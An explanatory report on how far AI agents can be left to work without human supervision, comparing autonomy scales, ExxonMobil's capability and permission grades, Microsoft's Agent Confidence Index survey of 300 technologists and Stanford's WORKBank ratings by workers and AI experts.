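# Which tasks AI agents can perform without supervision: expert judgement and measured performance

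## What working without supervision means

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. A chatbot asked about an unpaid bill replies with text, while an agent with access to the company's accounts can look up the bill, compare it with the original order and pay it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI, and reports that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025.

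Someone has to decide how much of an AI agent's work a person will check, and when. Checking takes time, so a business that checks everything gains less from the agent. Researchers study which tasks could go unchecked in two ways. They ask people, often technologists or workers who do the task themselves, how far they would leave an agent alone with it, and they give agents the tasks and count how often the results meet a standard.

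The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, a system that accomplishes tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a more practical definition to choose which products to include in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required that a system work with little human oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broadly stated goal, have write access to a computer, and handle new and loosely specified tasks. A fixed script that pays the rent on the first of every month also runs unsupervised, but it would fail that test. Unlike older unsupervised automation, agents exercise judgement in cases that no programmer specified in advance.

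### Who checks, and when

A task is a piece of work, smaller than a job, with a recognisable result. For example, paying a supplier's invoice is a task in which someone finds the matching order, confirms the price and quantity, enters the invoice in the accounts and sends the money.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay the 400 invoices it receives each week. An accounts clerk could approve each step, so that the agent stops after finding the order, after making the entry and before paying. The clerk could instead let the agent prepare the whole payment and check it once before the money is sent. The agent could also pay every invoice without approval, and the clerk could check 20 of the payments against the orders each Friday. Or nobody could check the payments, and the company would learn of a mistake when a supplier complained.

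Approving steps and reviewing the finished payment before the money is sent both count as human review, because a person can still stop an error. Friday's sample is checked after the money has been sent, so work checked only by sampling is unsupervised, even if the company calls the sample oversight. Sampling does help the company estimate how often the agent errs, and withdraw it if the rate is bad, but it is a poor way to catch particular mistakes. If four of the 400 payments were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

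Developers build these choices into software as settings. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, lets a developer choose whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and put seven in the "never" category. They also found that the category can be hard to apply, because a person may be talking to one agent while several others run behind it with no human input.

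Many real arrangements combine supervised and unsupervised work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, halts them and brings in a person. The invoice agent might pay anything under $500 and hold the rest, so whether the task is supervised would depend on the amount. The permission can also change over time. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels of permission for coding agents, from a person applying every change to the agent releasing software within a set policy, and an agent moves back down if its results deteriorate. Requiring more approvals is not always safer, because reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives this as a reason to let routine work proceed.

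### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale for grading autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after what the user does. To show that the levels do not depend on how good the agent is, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level and changes only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

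| Level and user's role | The research request, from Feng and colleagues | The same level applied to an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The clerk processes the invoice and calls on the agent to find the order |
| 2. Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps some steps and can take over any other | The clerk settles a disputed price while the agent makes the entries |
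| 3. Consultant | The user comments on the plan and sources, and can pause the agent but not take over | The agent does the work and asks which budget should bear the cost |
| 4. Approver | The user supplies passwords and confirms consequential choices | The agent stops only for the bank login or a payment above a limit |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off | The agent pays, and the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

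The agent asks questions at both level 3 and level 4, so the difference is easy to miss. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will start to agree without checking. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The possible exceptions are closed environments where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

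Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on something simple. Their example of a weak agent is one that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background with nobody watching. A high benchmark score therefore does not show how much freedom an agent has, nor does a product's freedom prove its skill.

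Staufer and colleagues applied the levels to 30 commercial products as of the end of 2025 and often found one product at several levels. Ordinary chat was at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product could reach levels 3 to 5. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, and some gave the user no way to step in during a task. On business platforms, people configured an agent at level 1 or 2, and it then ran at levels 3 to 5 when triggered by an event such as an incoming email.

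The scale has two gaps as a measure of supervision. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible "user", so a level 1 agent may have an operator without any person being involved. The levels also describe only the user's involvement while the agent works, not what happens to the output afterwards. A level 5 agent that drafts a report is still under human review if a manager reads and corrects the draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a level 4 agent that pays small invoices without asking is working unsupervised.

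Level numbers also do not carry over from one study to another. Lassiter and Bent sort the existing scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. "Consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of one scale and the user's role at level 3 of Feng and colleagues'. The Human Agency Scale in WORKBank, a survey of workers and AI experts, runs in the opposite direction, from H1, where the agent works alone, to H5, where continuous human involvement is essential. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which looks like a flat contradiction of the level 5 browser agents in the Index. I

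t is mostly a difference in definition: a browser agent that gives its user no way to intervene reaches level 5 by design, whether or not it can do every task well.

### Can it, and may it?

When an accounts clerk is asked "Would you let an agent pay invoices on its own?", the answer may concern whether the agent can do the task, whether the clerk trusts it to, whether the clerk wants it to, or whether the company allows it. These questions can have different answers. An agent might match invoices more accurately than the clerk does, and the clerk might still distrust it after one memorable error. Another clerk might trust it fully but prefer to keep the work because it brings contact with suppliers. A third might want to give the task up but be unable to because company rules require a person's signature on every payment.

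*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil agent system that repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data and is allowed to do less than it can. The company grades each agent system on two five-point scales, one for what it can technically do (C1 to C5) and one for what it may do (A1 to A5). This system is rated C4 because, when told to find and fix data gaps, it can locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair job. At A4, the matching permission level, it would do such work with nobody supervising the steps. ExxonMobil keeps it at A3, where a person monitors the outcomes and approves consequential actions, because a badly run repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on.

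A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells. It can complete tasks that people define (C3), but the company permits it only to advise (A2). The reasons for this limit are stronger here, since nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent source of truth, and an engineer cannot undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

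Zheng and colleagues assign C grades by the kind of behaviour a system shows, such as breaking a goal into steps, so C4 means that the system can do this sort of work, not that it usually gets the work right. They also disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether capability should limit permission. At ExxonMobil it does, and a simple tool that answers when called can never rise above A1. The calculator agent running unwatched in the background would break that rule. Feng and colleagues seem to be right about narrow tasks where mistakes matter little, and Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they allow that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tight scope.

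### Why studies rate tasks

Most attempts to rank work for AI start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The *Task Statements* file in release 31.0 lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to one occupation. A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant to the job and its average importance rating is at least 3.0; the others are "supplemental". According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), data from job holders and occupational experts cover 912 occupations, and the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 of them.

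A verdict on a whole job would be of little use, because an agent may be able to do only some of its tasks. O*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, including matching order forms with invoices, preparing payroll, banking cash and answering the telephone. An agent might match the forms without supervision but be unable to carry cash to the bank. Two people with the same job title may also have different amounts of work that an agent could take over. Preparing payroll, for example, has an importance score of 93 out of 100, but O*NET classes it as supplemental because too few clerks do it.

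*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment, reports a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that compared AI with human interviewers across 53,660 job applications. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire, so the experiment is evidence that AI can conduct the interview, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the rest of a recruiter's job.

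O\*NET's task statements were not written with agents in mind. Some combine several activities, as in one that covers filing, telephone calls and routine correspondence. Another is to comply with federal, state and company rules, which applies to all the clerk's work and could hardly be delegated by itself. The statements also leave out the stakes, which is a more serious problem for judging supervision. "Match order forms with invoices" covers both a $40 box of paper and a $400,000 machine, and a rater has to imagine one or the other.

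People are supervised too. In the same entry, 27% of bookkeeping clerks said they have "a lot" of freedom to make decisions without supervision, and 34% said they have "limited" freedom. A company that checks an agent's payments may be treating the agent as it treats a clerk.

### Ratings and measured success

Ratings by people are cheap enough to collect for hundreds of tasks, and they are the only direct way to learn whether people trust agents with a task and want them to do it. Raters can also draw on knowledge that no test contains, such as which supplier's invoices are always wrong. But ratings are weaker evidence of what agents can do. A respondent may be thinking of last year's model, or of a product that never had access to the right tools. A confidence score of 80 out of 100 also does not mean that the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

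Measured success shows only how often an agent met a stated standard on particular tasks under particular conditions. Some researchers use task length or complexity to measure autonomy, reasoning that an agent that can finish a day's work alone needs less help than one that can manage only ten minutes' work. But benchmarks usually record only whether the agent finished, and Feng and colleagues argue that they should also record how much help it needed. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", the agent first works alone. If it falls short of a set pass rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The agent's autonomy level is determined by the least involvement it needs to pass.

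This would be more informative than a plain pass rate, but it blurs the distinction its inventors drew. Failing the first round is a reason to keep a person in place only if the agent lacks the skill, and an agent can also fail because its developer built it to stop and ask.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't settle whether an agent should be allowed to work without supervision. An agent that handles 95% of invoices correctly makes 20 mistakes in a week of 400 invoices. If all 20 are duplicate payments that suppliers will refund, a company might let the agent work without review. If one of them sends a large sum to a fraudster's account, the company probably would not, even though the success rate is the same.

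## The Agent Confidence Index: 300 technologists rate 101 tasks

The Agent Confidence Index is a 2026 survey of how far 300 technologists trust AI agents with 101 tasks. MIT Technology Review Insights produced it, and Microsoft sponsored it. The tasks all come from the work of software, data and cloud teams, so the index doesn't cover invoices or payroll. But it gives separate results for each task, and the respondents work in the field.

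The average score was 64 out of 100, and thirty tasks scored above 70. Producing automated reports scored highest, at 83.5. Configuring a service mesh, the software that controls how the parts of a large application communicate, scored only 37.5. Microsoft concludes that technical teams now trust agents to "own" the highest-scoring tasks. The broad order of the tasks is believable, but that conclusion goes well beyond what the survey measured.

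### Who answered, and how

Microsoft's *The 2026 Agent Confidence Index*, a blog post presenting the results, describes the respondents as technical experts in AI, data and cloud computing, from 12 industries and four regions. It calls them the people building with agents, while Smith (2026), in *Data Workflows Rank Highest in AI Confidence*, calls them customers. The respondents are probably friendlier to agents than technologists in general, since a team that tried agents and gave up is less likely to count as building with them. They also have some personal stake in the technology. In areas such as system reliability and data pipelines, at least 80% of them expect agents to create good career opportunities.

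Neither account explains how the respondents were recruited, when they answered or what jobs they hold. Smith's article appeared on 9 July 2026, so they were rating agents from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Job titles would be particularly useful, because an engineer who renews certificates every month may have different grounds for confidence than a director who has never renewed one. For a separate survey of 300 technology executives, MIT Technology Review Insights did publish the months of fieldwork, the respondents' job titles and their companies' revenue.

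Smith reports that respondents rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. MIT Technology Review Insights' summary of the report describes the ranking as based on "respondents' confidence in agents acting on their behalf". Smith, the summary and Microsoft's post all omit the exact wording of the question and the method for combining 300 people's answers into one score. The full report, a free download from Microsoft, breaks down all 101 tasks by role and workflow.

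The published scores probably come from some conversion of the ratings other than a simple average. All eight task scores in Microsoft's post end in .5. If they were averages rounded to the nearest half point, about half of them should be whole numbers, and the chance of all eight ending in .5 would be 1 in 256.

It is also unclear whether every respondent rated all 101 tasks. That is a lot for one person, so the survey could have given the cloud tasks to cloud specialists and the data tasks to data specialists. In that case, a higher score for data work might only mean that data specialists are more optimistic.

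### Which tasks scored high and low

The table lists fourteen of the 101 tasks, with scores from Microsoft and Smith. The whole-number scores come from Smith's article, which rounds some half points up (83.5 becomes 84, for example), so they could be half a point too high.

| Task | Score | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Automated report generation and distribution | 83.5 | Pulling figures from company data, putting them into a standard report and sending it out |
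| Boilerplate code for new features | 82.5 | Writing the routine code that most new features need, such as a form that saves its entries |
| Data quality monitoring and anomaly detection | 82 | Watching for missing or impossible values, such as a customer aged 212 |
| Certificate expiration monitoring and renewal | 81.5 | Replacing the digital certificates that prove a website's identity before they run out |
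| Data profiling and statistical analysis | 81 | Describing a dataset: what each column holds, its range and how much is missing |
| Real-time data stream monitoring | 80.5 | Watching data as it arrives, such as card payments, and raising an alert if the flow changes |
| Release notes from commit history | 79.5 | Turning programmers' log of code changes into a readable list of what is new |
| Automated code review and style enforcement | 73.5 | Reading proposed code and flagging likely errors and breaches of house style |
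| Memory leak detection | 48.5 | Finding where a program keeps taking up memory and never releases it, until it slows or crashes |
| Database schema migration scripting | 46.5 | Writing the commands that reorganise a database, such as splitting one address column into four, without losing data |
| Legacy system data extraction and modernisation | 46 | Getting data out of an old system and into a form that current software can use |
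| Feature engineering pipeline automation | 44.5 | Turning raw records into inputs for a prediction model, such as "days since last purchase" |
| Disaster recovery testing and validation | 43 | Rehearsing a serious failure by restoring systems from backup and confirming that they work |
| Service mesh configuration and troubleshooting | 37.5 | Setting and repairing the rules by which an application's many small programs find and call one another |

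A task's category is a poor guide to its score. Six tasks scored above 80, and four of those are data tasks: reports, data quality, profiling and stream monitoring. MIT Technology Review Insights calls data the "breakthrough domain" because of results like these, and argues that structured data gives agents a reliable basis for decisions. But feature engineering and legacy extraction are also data tasks, and they scored near the bottom. The highest and lowest scores for data tasks in the table are 39 points apart. The gap is 36 points for AI work, which includes most of the coding, and 44 points for cloud work.

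Similar-looking tasks can also have very different scores. Boilerplate code and schema migration both involve writing code, but schema migration scored 36 points lower, even though the migration script may well be shorter. Watching for odd values in a dataset scored 82, while watching for a memory leak, which also means noticing abnormal numbers, scored 48.5. Smith puts network intrusion detection, another search for unusual patterns, among the tasks with much lower confidence.

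### Why some tasks scored higher

Microsoft describes the top tasks as predictable and draining, the sort of work that interrupts people or keeps them up late. People have good reason to want to hand over draining tasks, but that doesn't make agents any better at them. Respondents' scores may partly reflect which tasks they want to hand over. For example, an engineer who has got up at 3 a.m. to replace an expired certificate might score that task too high because they want an agent to do it.

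Predictability is a better explanation. An engineer can write down in advance nearly everything involved in renewing a certificate. By contrast, Microsoft notes that memory leaks depend on how a system behaves under load, and that the conditions vary between installations. A service mesh affects many systems, so a rule that fixes the connection between two programs may break the connection between two others.

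MIT Technology Review Insights also says that confidence is surging for measurable tasks, but this fits the table less well. A disaster recovery rehearsal scored 43, even though it is easy to measure whether the systems come back within the time allowed. Memory use is another example, since it can be plotted on a graph. A measurable result may be necessary for high confidence, but going by these scores, it isn't enough.

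The report attributes the low scores mainly to missing business context. It argues, in a passage quoted by Smith, that more complex tasks need more reasoning and more knowledge of the business, and that the means of supplying agents with this knowledge are "still at an early stage of development". In legacy extraction, for example, an old customer database might have a column called STAT2, filled with the numbers 1 to 7, whose meaning was known only to an employee who has since retired. An agent could copy the column perfectly without knowing which number marks a closed account. Feature engineering is difficult for the same reason, because choosing useful inputs for predicting which customers will leave requires some idea of why they leave.

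If this explanation is right, some low scores could rise without any improvement in the underlying models, because companies document their systems and connect agents to the documents. The explanation is less convincing for schema migration, since a database's structure is usually written down where an agent can read it. Microsoft says migration carries real stakes, and an engineer might well rate an agent lower on a task because a mistake could destroy customer records, even if they think the agent would usually get the script right.

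Another likely reason for the high scores, which neither Microsoft nor Smith mentions, is that ordinary software already does several of the top tasks. Companies have long used fixed scripts to renew certificates, send scheduled reports and raise alerts on data streams. Respondents who are confident about certificate renewal may be thinking of how reliably those scripts run. That confidence would be reasonable, but weak evidence that they trust an agent's judgement. The scores for boilerplate code and release notes are better evidence, because fixed scripts do those tasks badly.

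### Do teams trust agents to "own" the top tasks?

Microsoft writes that the high-scoring tasks are "work technical teams now trust agents to own", and that leading teams already delegate them regularly. Owning a task presumably means doing it unsupervised, which a high score doesn't necessarily imply. An engineer might give an agent 90 for release notes and still read them before publication, because that takes only a minute. If the notes are for colleagues who will forgive a mistake, another engineer might publish them unread despite giving the agent 60.

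The phrase "acting on their behalf" is also ambiguous, since an assistant who drafts a letter for someone else to sign is acting on that person's behalf. Microsoft takes a high score to mean that teams trust agents to own the task, and the 37.5 at the bottom to mean that experts see agents helping, though "not carrying the work alone". Microsoft does not specify in the post the score at which agents go from helping with a task to owning it.

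Several of the top tasks also leave the important decision to a person. An agent that monitors a data stream raises an alert, and an engineer decides what to do. Letting an agent monitor the stream requires much less trust than letting it act on what it finds. Similarly, an agent that profiles a dataset produces a description for an analyst to use. Of the six tasks that scored above 80, only certificate renewal clearly requires the agent to change a running system.

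In the same survey, 59% of respondents named "keeping humans in the loop" as their top priority in adopting agents, ahead of better monitoring tools and governance documents. The question was about adoption in general, so this result doesn't refute the claim about ownership. A respondent could want a person involved in every schema migration but not in the weekly sales report. Microsoft also recommends in its post that a person sign off on any decision that is high-stakes, depends on context or is hard to undo.

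The report also distinguishes single tasks from whole workflows. In another passage that Smith quotes, it predicts that engineers and architects will remain "heavily involved" in AI workflows for at least the next couple of years, even while agents carry out individual tasks. For example, an agent might write the boilerplate, check the style and draft the release notes for a new version of an app, while an engineer decides whether it is ready to release.

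*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports similar findings from a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries, run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Respondents' use of agents at work had risen sharply over the past year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

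### Why a confidence score is not a success rate

Smith prints the scores with percentage signs, but respondents can't have meant them as success rates. If an agent renewed 82% of a company's 200 certificates, 36 renewals would fail in each round, and any of those failures could make a website unreachable. An engineer who expected that result would score the agent near the bottom of the scale.

The score also isn't the share of people who trust the agent. If the scores are averages, a single score per task doesn't show how much people disagreed. A score of 83.5 could mean that nearly everyone chose a number in the eighties, or that 250 people chose 100 and the other 50 chose 1. In the second case, somebody would need to find out what the 50 had seen.

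People can also be confident when they have no good way of checking whether they are right. Harness' *Organizations Are Confident Their Agents Are Behaving. But They Can't Check* describes a 2026 survey of 700 organisations that already run agents. Of these, 77% were confident that they had a complete list of the agents, models and connections they were running, but only 44% used software that could verify the list. At least 33% were therefore confident without the software, though some of them may be small enough to keep a list by hand. Harness sells controls for agents and benefits from making the gap look wide, but its result is still a good reason not to treat stated confidence as a measure of whether people are right.

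Respondents to the Agent Confidence Index may have had much better grounds for their ratings, since an engineer who reads an agent's code every day sees many of its mistakes. But the scores alone don't show which respondents had that kind of experience and which had only watched a demonstration.

### Microsoft's interest in the results

MIT Technology Review Insights is the custom-content arm of *MIT Technology Review*. According to its summary, the magazine's editorial staff did not write the report, and people rather than AI tools wrote the survey and collected the data. Microsoft sells agents and the software for building and managing them. Its post follows the low scores for database migration and memory leaks immediately with Microsoft products meant to help with each. Jeremy Winter, one of the experts quoted in the summary, is a Microsoft vice president.

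None of this means the figures are false, and a sponsor that wanted only good news could have left out the 37.5 figure. The sponsorship casts more doubt on the overall level of the scores than on their order. Friendly respondents or an encouraging question would tend to raise the score for every task, so report generation would still rank above service mesh configuration.

The average of 64 is especially sensitive to which tasks are on the list. Microsoft calls them "101 of the top tasks" but doesn't explain who chose them. Adding twenty tasks with scores of around 40 would lower the average to 60 without changing any existing score. Because the average applies only to this list, it would be a mistake to quote it as the level of trust in agents generally.

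Microsoft's commentary is also more optimistic than its scores justify. It describes the lower-ranked tasks as "still high in absolute terms", but 37.5 is well below the middle of a scale from 1 to 100. So are the other five low scores in the table, though the score for memory leaks is closer to the middle. Microsoft adds that confidence in these tasks is "still climbing", but one survey can't show that, and the post gives no earlier scores for comparison. Trust in agents can also fall. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a drop from 75% to 56% between surveys in July and August 2026.

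### How to use the ranking

Small differences in rank mean very little. Suppose the scores are averages and individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 20 points, a plausible guess for a 100-point scale. A task rated by all 300 people would then have a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, and a task rated by only 100 specialists would have a margin of nearly 4 points. The six tasks above 80 are all within 3 points of each other, so their order doesn't show that agents have earned more trust with reports than with data streams.

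The 36-point gap between boilerplate code and schema migration is far too big to be due to chance. It is also hard to attribute to a sample that favours AI, since enthusiasts would have rated both tasks highly. Technologists evidently see a real difference between the two kinds of work, and they are in a good position to notice one.

This makes the index most useful for deciding which tasks to try first. A cloud team with no experience of agents could sensibly start with certificate renewal and leave the service mesh until later. It would still need to count failed renewals for a few months before it stopped checking the agent's work.

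## WORKBank: workers and AI experts rate 844 computer tasks

WORKBank, a Stanford University database, covers 844 computer tasks in 104 occupations, from payroll clerks to mathematicians. People who do each task rated how much they want an AI agent to take it over, and AI researchers and engineers rated how well agents could do it. These ratings are separate, whereas a score in the Agent Confidence Index may combine what a technologist thinks agents can do with what that person would like to hand over. Both groups in WORKBank also rated how much a person would need to be involved in each task.

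Shao, Zope and colleagues collected the ratings for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) between January and May 2025, so the experts had much weaker agents in mind than today's. Other researchers still use the data. For example, *JobBench* (2026) bases its 130 test tasks for agents on the workers' preferences.

### How the researchers chose tasks and raters

Shao and colleagues started with the 18,796 tasks in O\*NET release 29.2. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove occupations that don't mainly involve computers and tasks that a worker couldn't finish on one. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month or that O\*NET labels neither core nor supplemental. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Keeping only the occupations where at least ten workers had answered the survey reduced the list to 844 tasks.

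The monthly rule excludes annual work such as closing a company's accounts, where a mistake may do more harm than one in the weekly bookkeeping. O\*NET also omits some tasks. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. An agent that could do every listed task in an occupation might therefore still be unable to do the whole job.

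The 1,500 workers came from LinkedIn, the paid-survey site Prolific, and the freelancing site Upwork. Their mix of industries resembled that of the US workforce, but they were somewhat younger. Many occupations only just passed the threshold, with ten or eleven respondents each.

The 52 AI experts were 25 PhD students, six postdoctoral researchers, six professors and 15 people from industry. Fourteen of the students and postdocs were at Stanford. All the experts knew language models or agents well, but probably few had worked as payroll clerks or travel agents, and they had to judge such work largely from O\*NET's one-sentence descriptions. At least two experts rated each task, and the WORKBank researchers obtained more reviews when the ratings were far apart.

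### What the survey asked

Workers first answered five open questions aloud about their jobs and how they would use AI. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they first rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it. They then answered the main question: if an AI could do the task completely, "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?" Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

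Because the question assumes that the AI can do the task, a low score should reflect unwillingness to let the AI do it rather than doubt about its ability. Some workers probably found it hard to ignore their doubts, especially if they had just described an AI tool's mistakes.

In the other main question, workers rated how much of their collaboration an AI would need "to complete this task effectively". They used the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues designed for the study.

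| Level | Definition | What it could mean for paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own | The agent matches and pays every invoice |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best work | The clerk answers an occasional question about an unclear invoice |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | The agent matches the orders while the clerk deals with suppliers and disputed prices |
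| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | The clerk has to decide which budget pays for most invoices |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | The clerk guides the agent through every invoice |

Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suited to automation, and tasks at H3 to H5 suited to agents that help a person do the work. They do not treat a higher level as better.

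H1 is WORKBank's closest rating to unsupervised work. Checking an agent's output should count as involvement, because the survey listed the need for "validation or oversight" as a possible reason for collaboration. But only workers who chose H3 or above saw that list, so a bookkeeper who thought an agent could do everything except the final check might have chosen H1 or H2.

The paper also calls the workers' answers their "desired" levels, although the question asked how much collaboration would be needed. A worker who chose H4 may have thought an agent would fail without help, but might have preferred one that didn't need it.

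### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Workers' average desire for automation was above 3 for 389 of the 844 tasks (46.1%). Only 60 tasks averaged 4 or more, and 52 averaged 2 or less. Tax preparers gave the highest rating, 5.0, to scheduling appointments with clients. Emergency dispatchers gave 4.67 to keeping files such as staff rosters and call-out lists, and payroll clerks gave 4.60 to adjusting pay after earlier errors. Among the lowest ratings were 1.5 from ticket agents for tracing lost baggage and 1.6 from editors for writing stories and articles.

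Workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks whose automation made them worry about their jobs (−0.22). Workers cited freeing up time for higher-value work in 69% of favourable answers, and repetition or tedium in 47%. In the arts, design and media, workers rated only 17.1% of tasks above 3. One art director would accept help with sorting photographs but wanted "no content creation".

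Later accounts have misreported some of these figures. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that 46.1% of workers want AI to take over the tasks, but the figure is a share of tasks, not of workers.

In the paper, 28% of participants voiced a fear or negative feeling when asked how they would use AI, and 45% of that group, or about one in eight participants, were concerned about trust. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead gives 45% as the share of all workers surveyed who doubted AI's accuracy and reliability. Other workers may have had doubts they didn't mention, but the survey is weak evidence of widespread distrust.

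### The four zones

Shao and colleagues divided the tasks into four zones, based on how much workers wanted them automated and how experts rated agents' ability to do them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, names occupations that illustrate each zone. The table pairs some of these occupations with tasks that probably match them, taken from the paper and from Stanford HAI's article.

| Zone | Workers' desire | Experts' rating of capability | Tasks | Example |
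|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | High | High | 364 (43%) | Tax preparers: scheduling appointments with clients |
| Red light | Low | High | 267 (32%) | Logistics analysts: asking possible suppliers what materials they have |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 107 (13%) | Video game designers: creating production schedules |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 106 (13%) | Ticket agents: tracing lost baggage |

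The two high-desire zones contain 471 tasks, 82 more than the number that workers rated above 3, so "high" evidently includes some middling ratings, probably those of exactly 3. If the same cut-off applies to capability, a task could be in the green-light zone with middling scores from both workers and experts.

The experts rated agents' capability on the high side for 631 tasks, or 75%. They rated the need for human involvement separately, so this figure isn't the share of tasks they thought agents could do alone. An expert could think agents capable of most of a task and still place it at H2 or H3. A green light is therefore a good reason to try an agent on the task, but it doesn't justify leaving the results unchecked.

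The two ratings were weakly related, with a Spearman correlation of 0.17. This measure compares how two groups rank the same items, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Whether workers strongly want to hand over a task is therefore a poor guide to whether experts think an agent can do it. The same caution applies to the draining tasks near the top of the Agent Confidence Index.

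The paper also reports that 41% of its matches between start-ups and tasks fall in the red-light and low-priority zones, and calls this a critical mismatch with what workers want. But those zones contain 44% of the tasks, so 41% is about the share we would expect if start-ups ignored the zones.

### Where experts saw little need for people

Experts rated 16 of the 104 occupations as mainly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders, travel agents, medical transcriptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Shao and colleagues observe that occupations with more routine tasks and easily verified results tended to need less human involvement. A proofreader's corrections, for example, are easy to verify because a second reader can quickly see whether a spelling is wrong.

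"Mainly H1" means H1 was the most common level among an occupation's tasks. WORKBank has about eight tasks per occupation, so an occupation could get this label with only three tasks at H1 if the other five were spread over several levels. The label covers only the tasks listed under that job title. Experts rated programmers' tasks mainly H1 and IT project managers' tasks mainly H4, although the two may work on the same software.

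The experts rated only two occupations mainly H5, mathematicians and aerospace engineers. The rating for mathematicians now looks wrong, as a later section describes, but in early 2025 some mathematicians agreed with it. One number theorist in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Another, who turned proofs into a form a computer can check, already used an AI model for coding and hoped a stronger one would fill gaps in mathematical proofs.

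The experts' ratings can depend heavily on the job title a task is listed under. Of the respondents listed under aerospace engineering, one described designing and maintaining aircraft, while another was a final-year student who spent most of the time programming simulations of rockets. The experts might have rated much of the student's work H1 if it had been listed under "computer programmer".

Shao and colleagues compared H5 tasks with other tasks on four rated traits: physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialist knowledge, and interpersonal communication or empathy. Interpersonal communication distinguished H5 tasks in both the workers' and the experts' ratings, while specialist knowledge did so only in the experts'. Workers rated these traits just before choosing a level, which may have prompted some of them to connect the two. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent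 can't easily acquire a client's trust or knowledge that nobody has written down.

It is more surprising that high stakes did not stand out in either group, but the scale measures how much help the agent needs rather than how serious a mistake would be.

### Workers wanted more human involvement

Workers and experts gave the same level for 26.9% of tasks, which is poor agreement, since two people choosing at random among five levels would match 20% of the time. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for 25.6%. The workers' level was two steps higher on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

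Workers most often chose H3, equal partnership, in 47 occupations, H2 in 37 and H1 in only two. Editors were the only group that most often chose H5. One editor in the survey would use AI for basic grammar if forced to, but would check each suggestion "very carefully".

The table shows seven of the ten occupations with the largest differences.

| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level |
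|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | H2 | H1 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

The bookkeepers' small disagreement with the experts bears directly on supervision because it is about whether the clerk has any part in the work. The gap is much larger for financial examiners, who check whether banks and other firms comply with the law. The experts may have known that a model could compare a bank's records with the rules, while the examiners may have been thinking of records that a bank had reason to make misleading.

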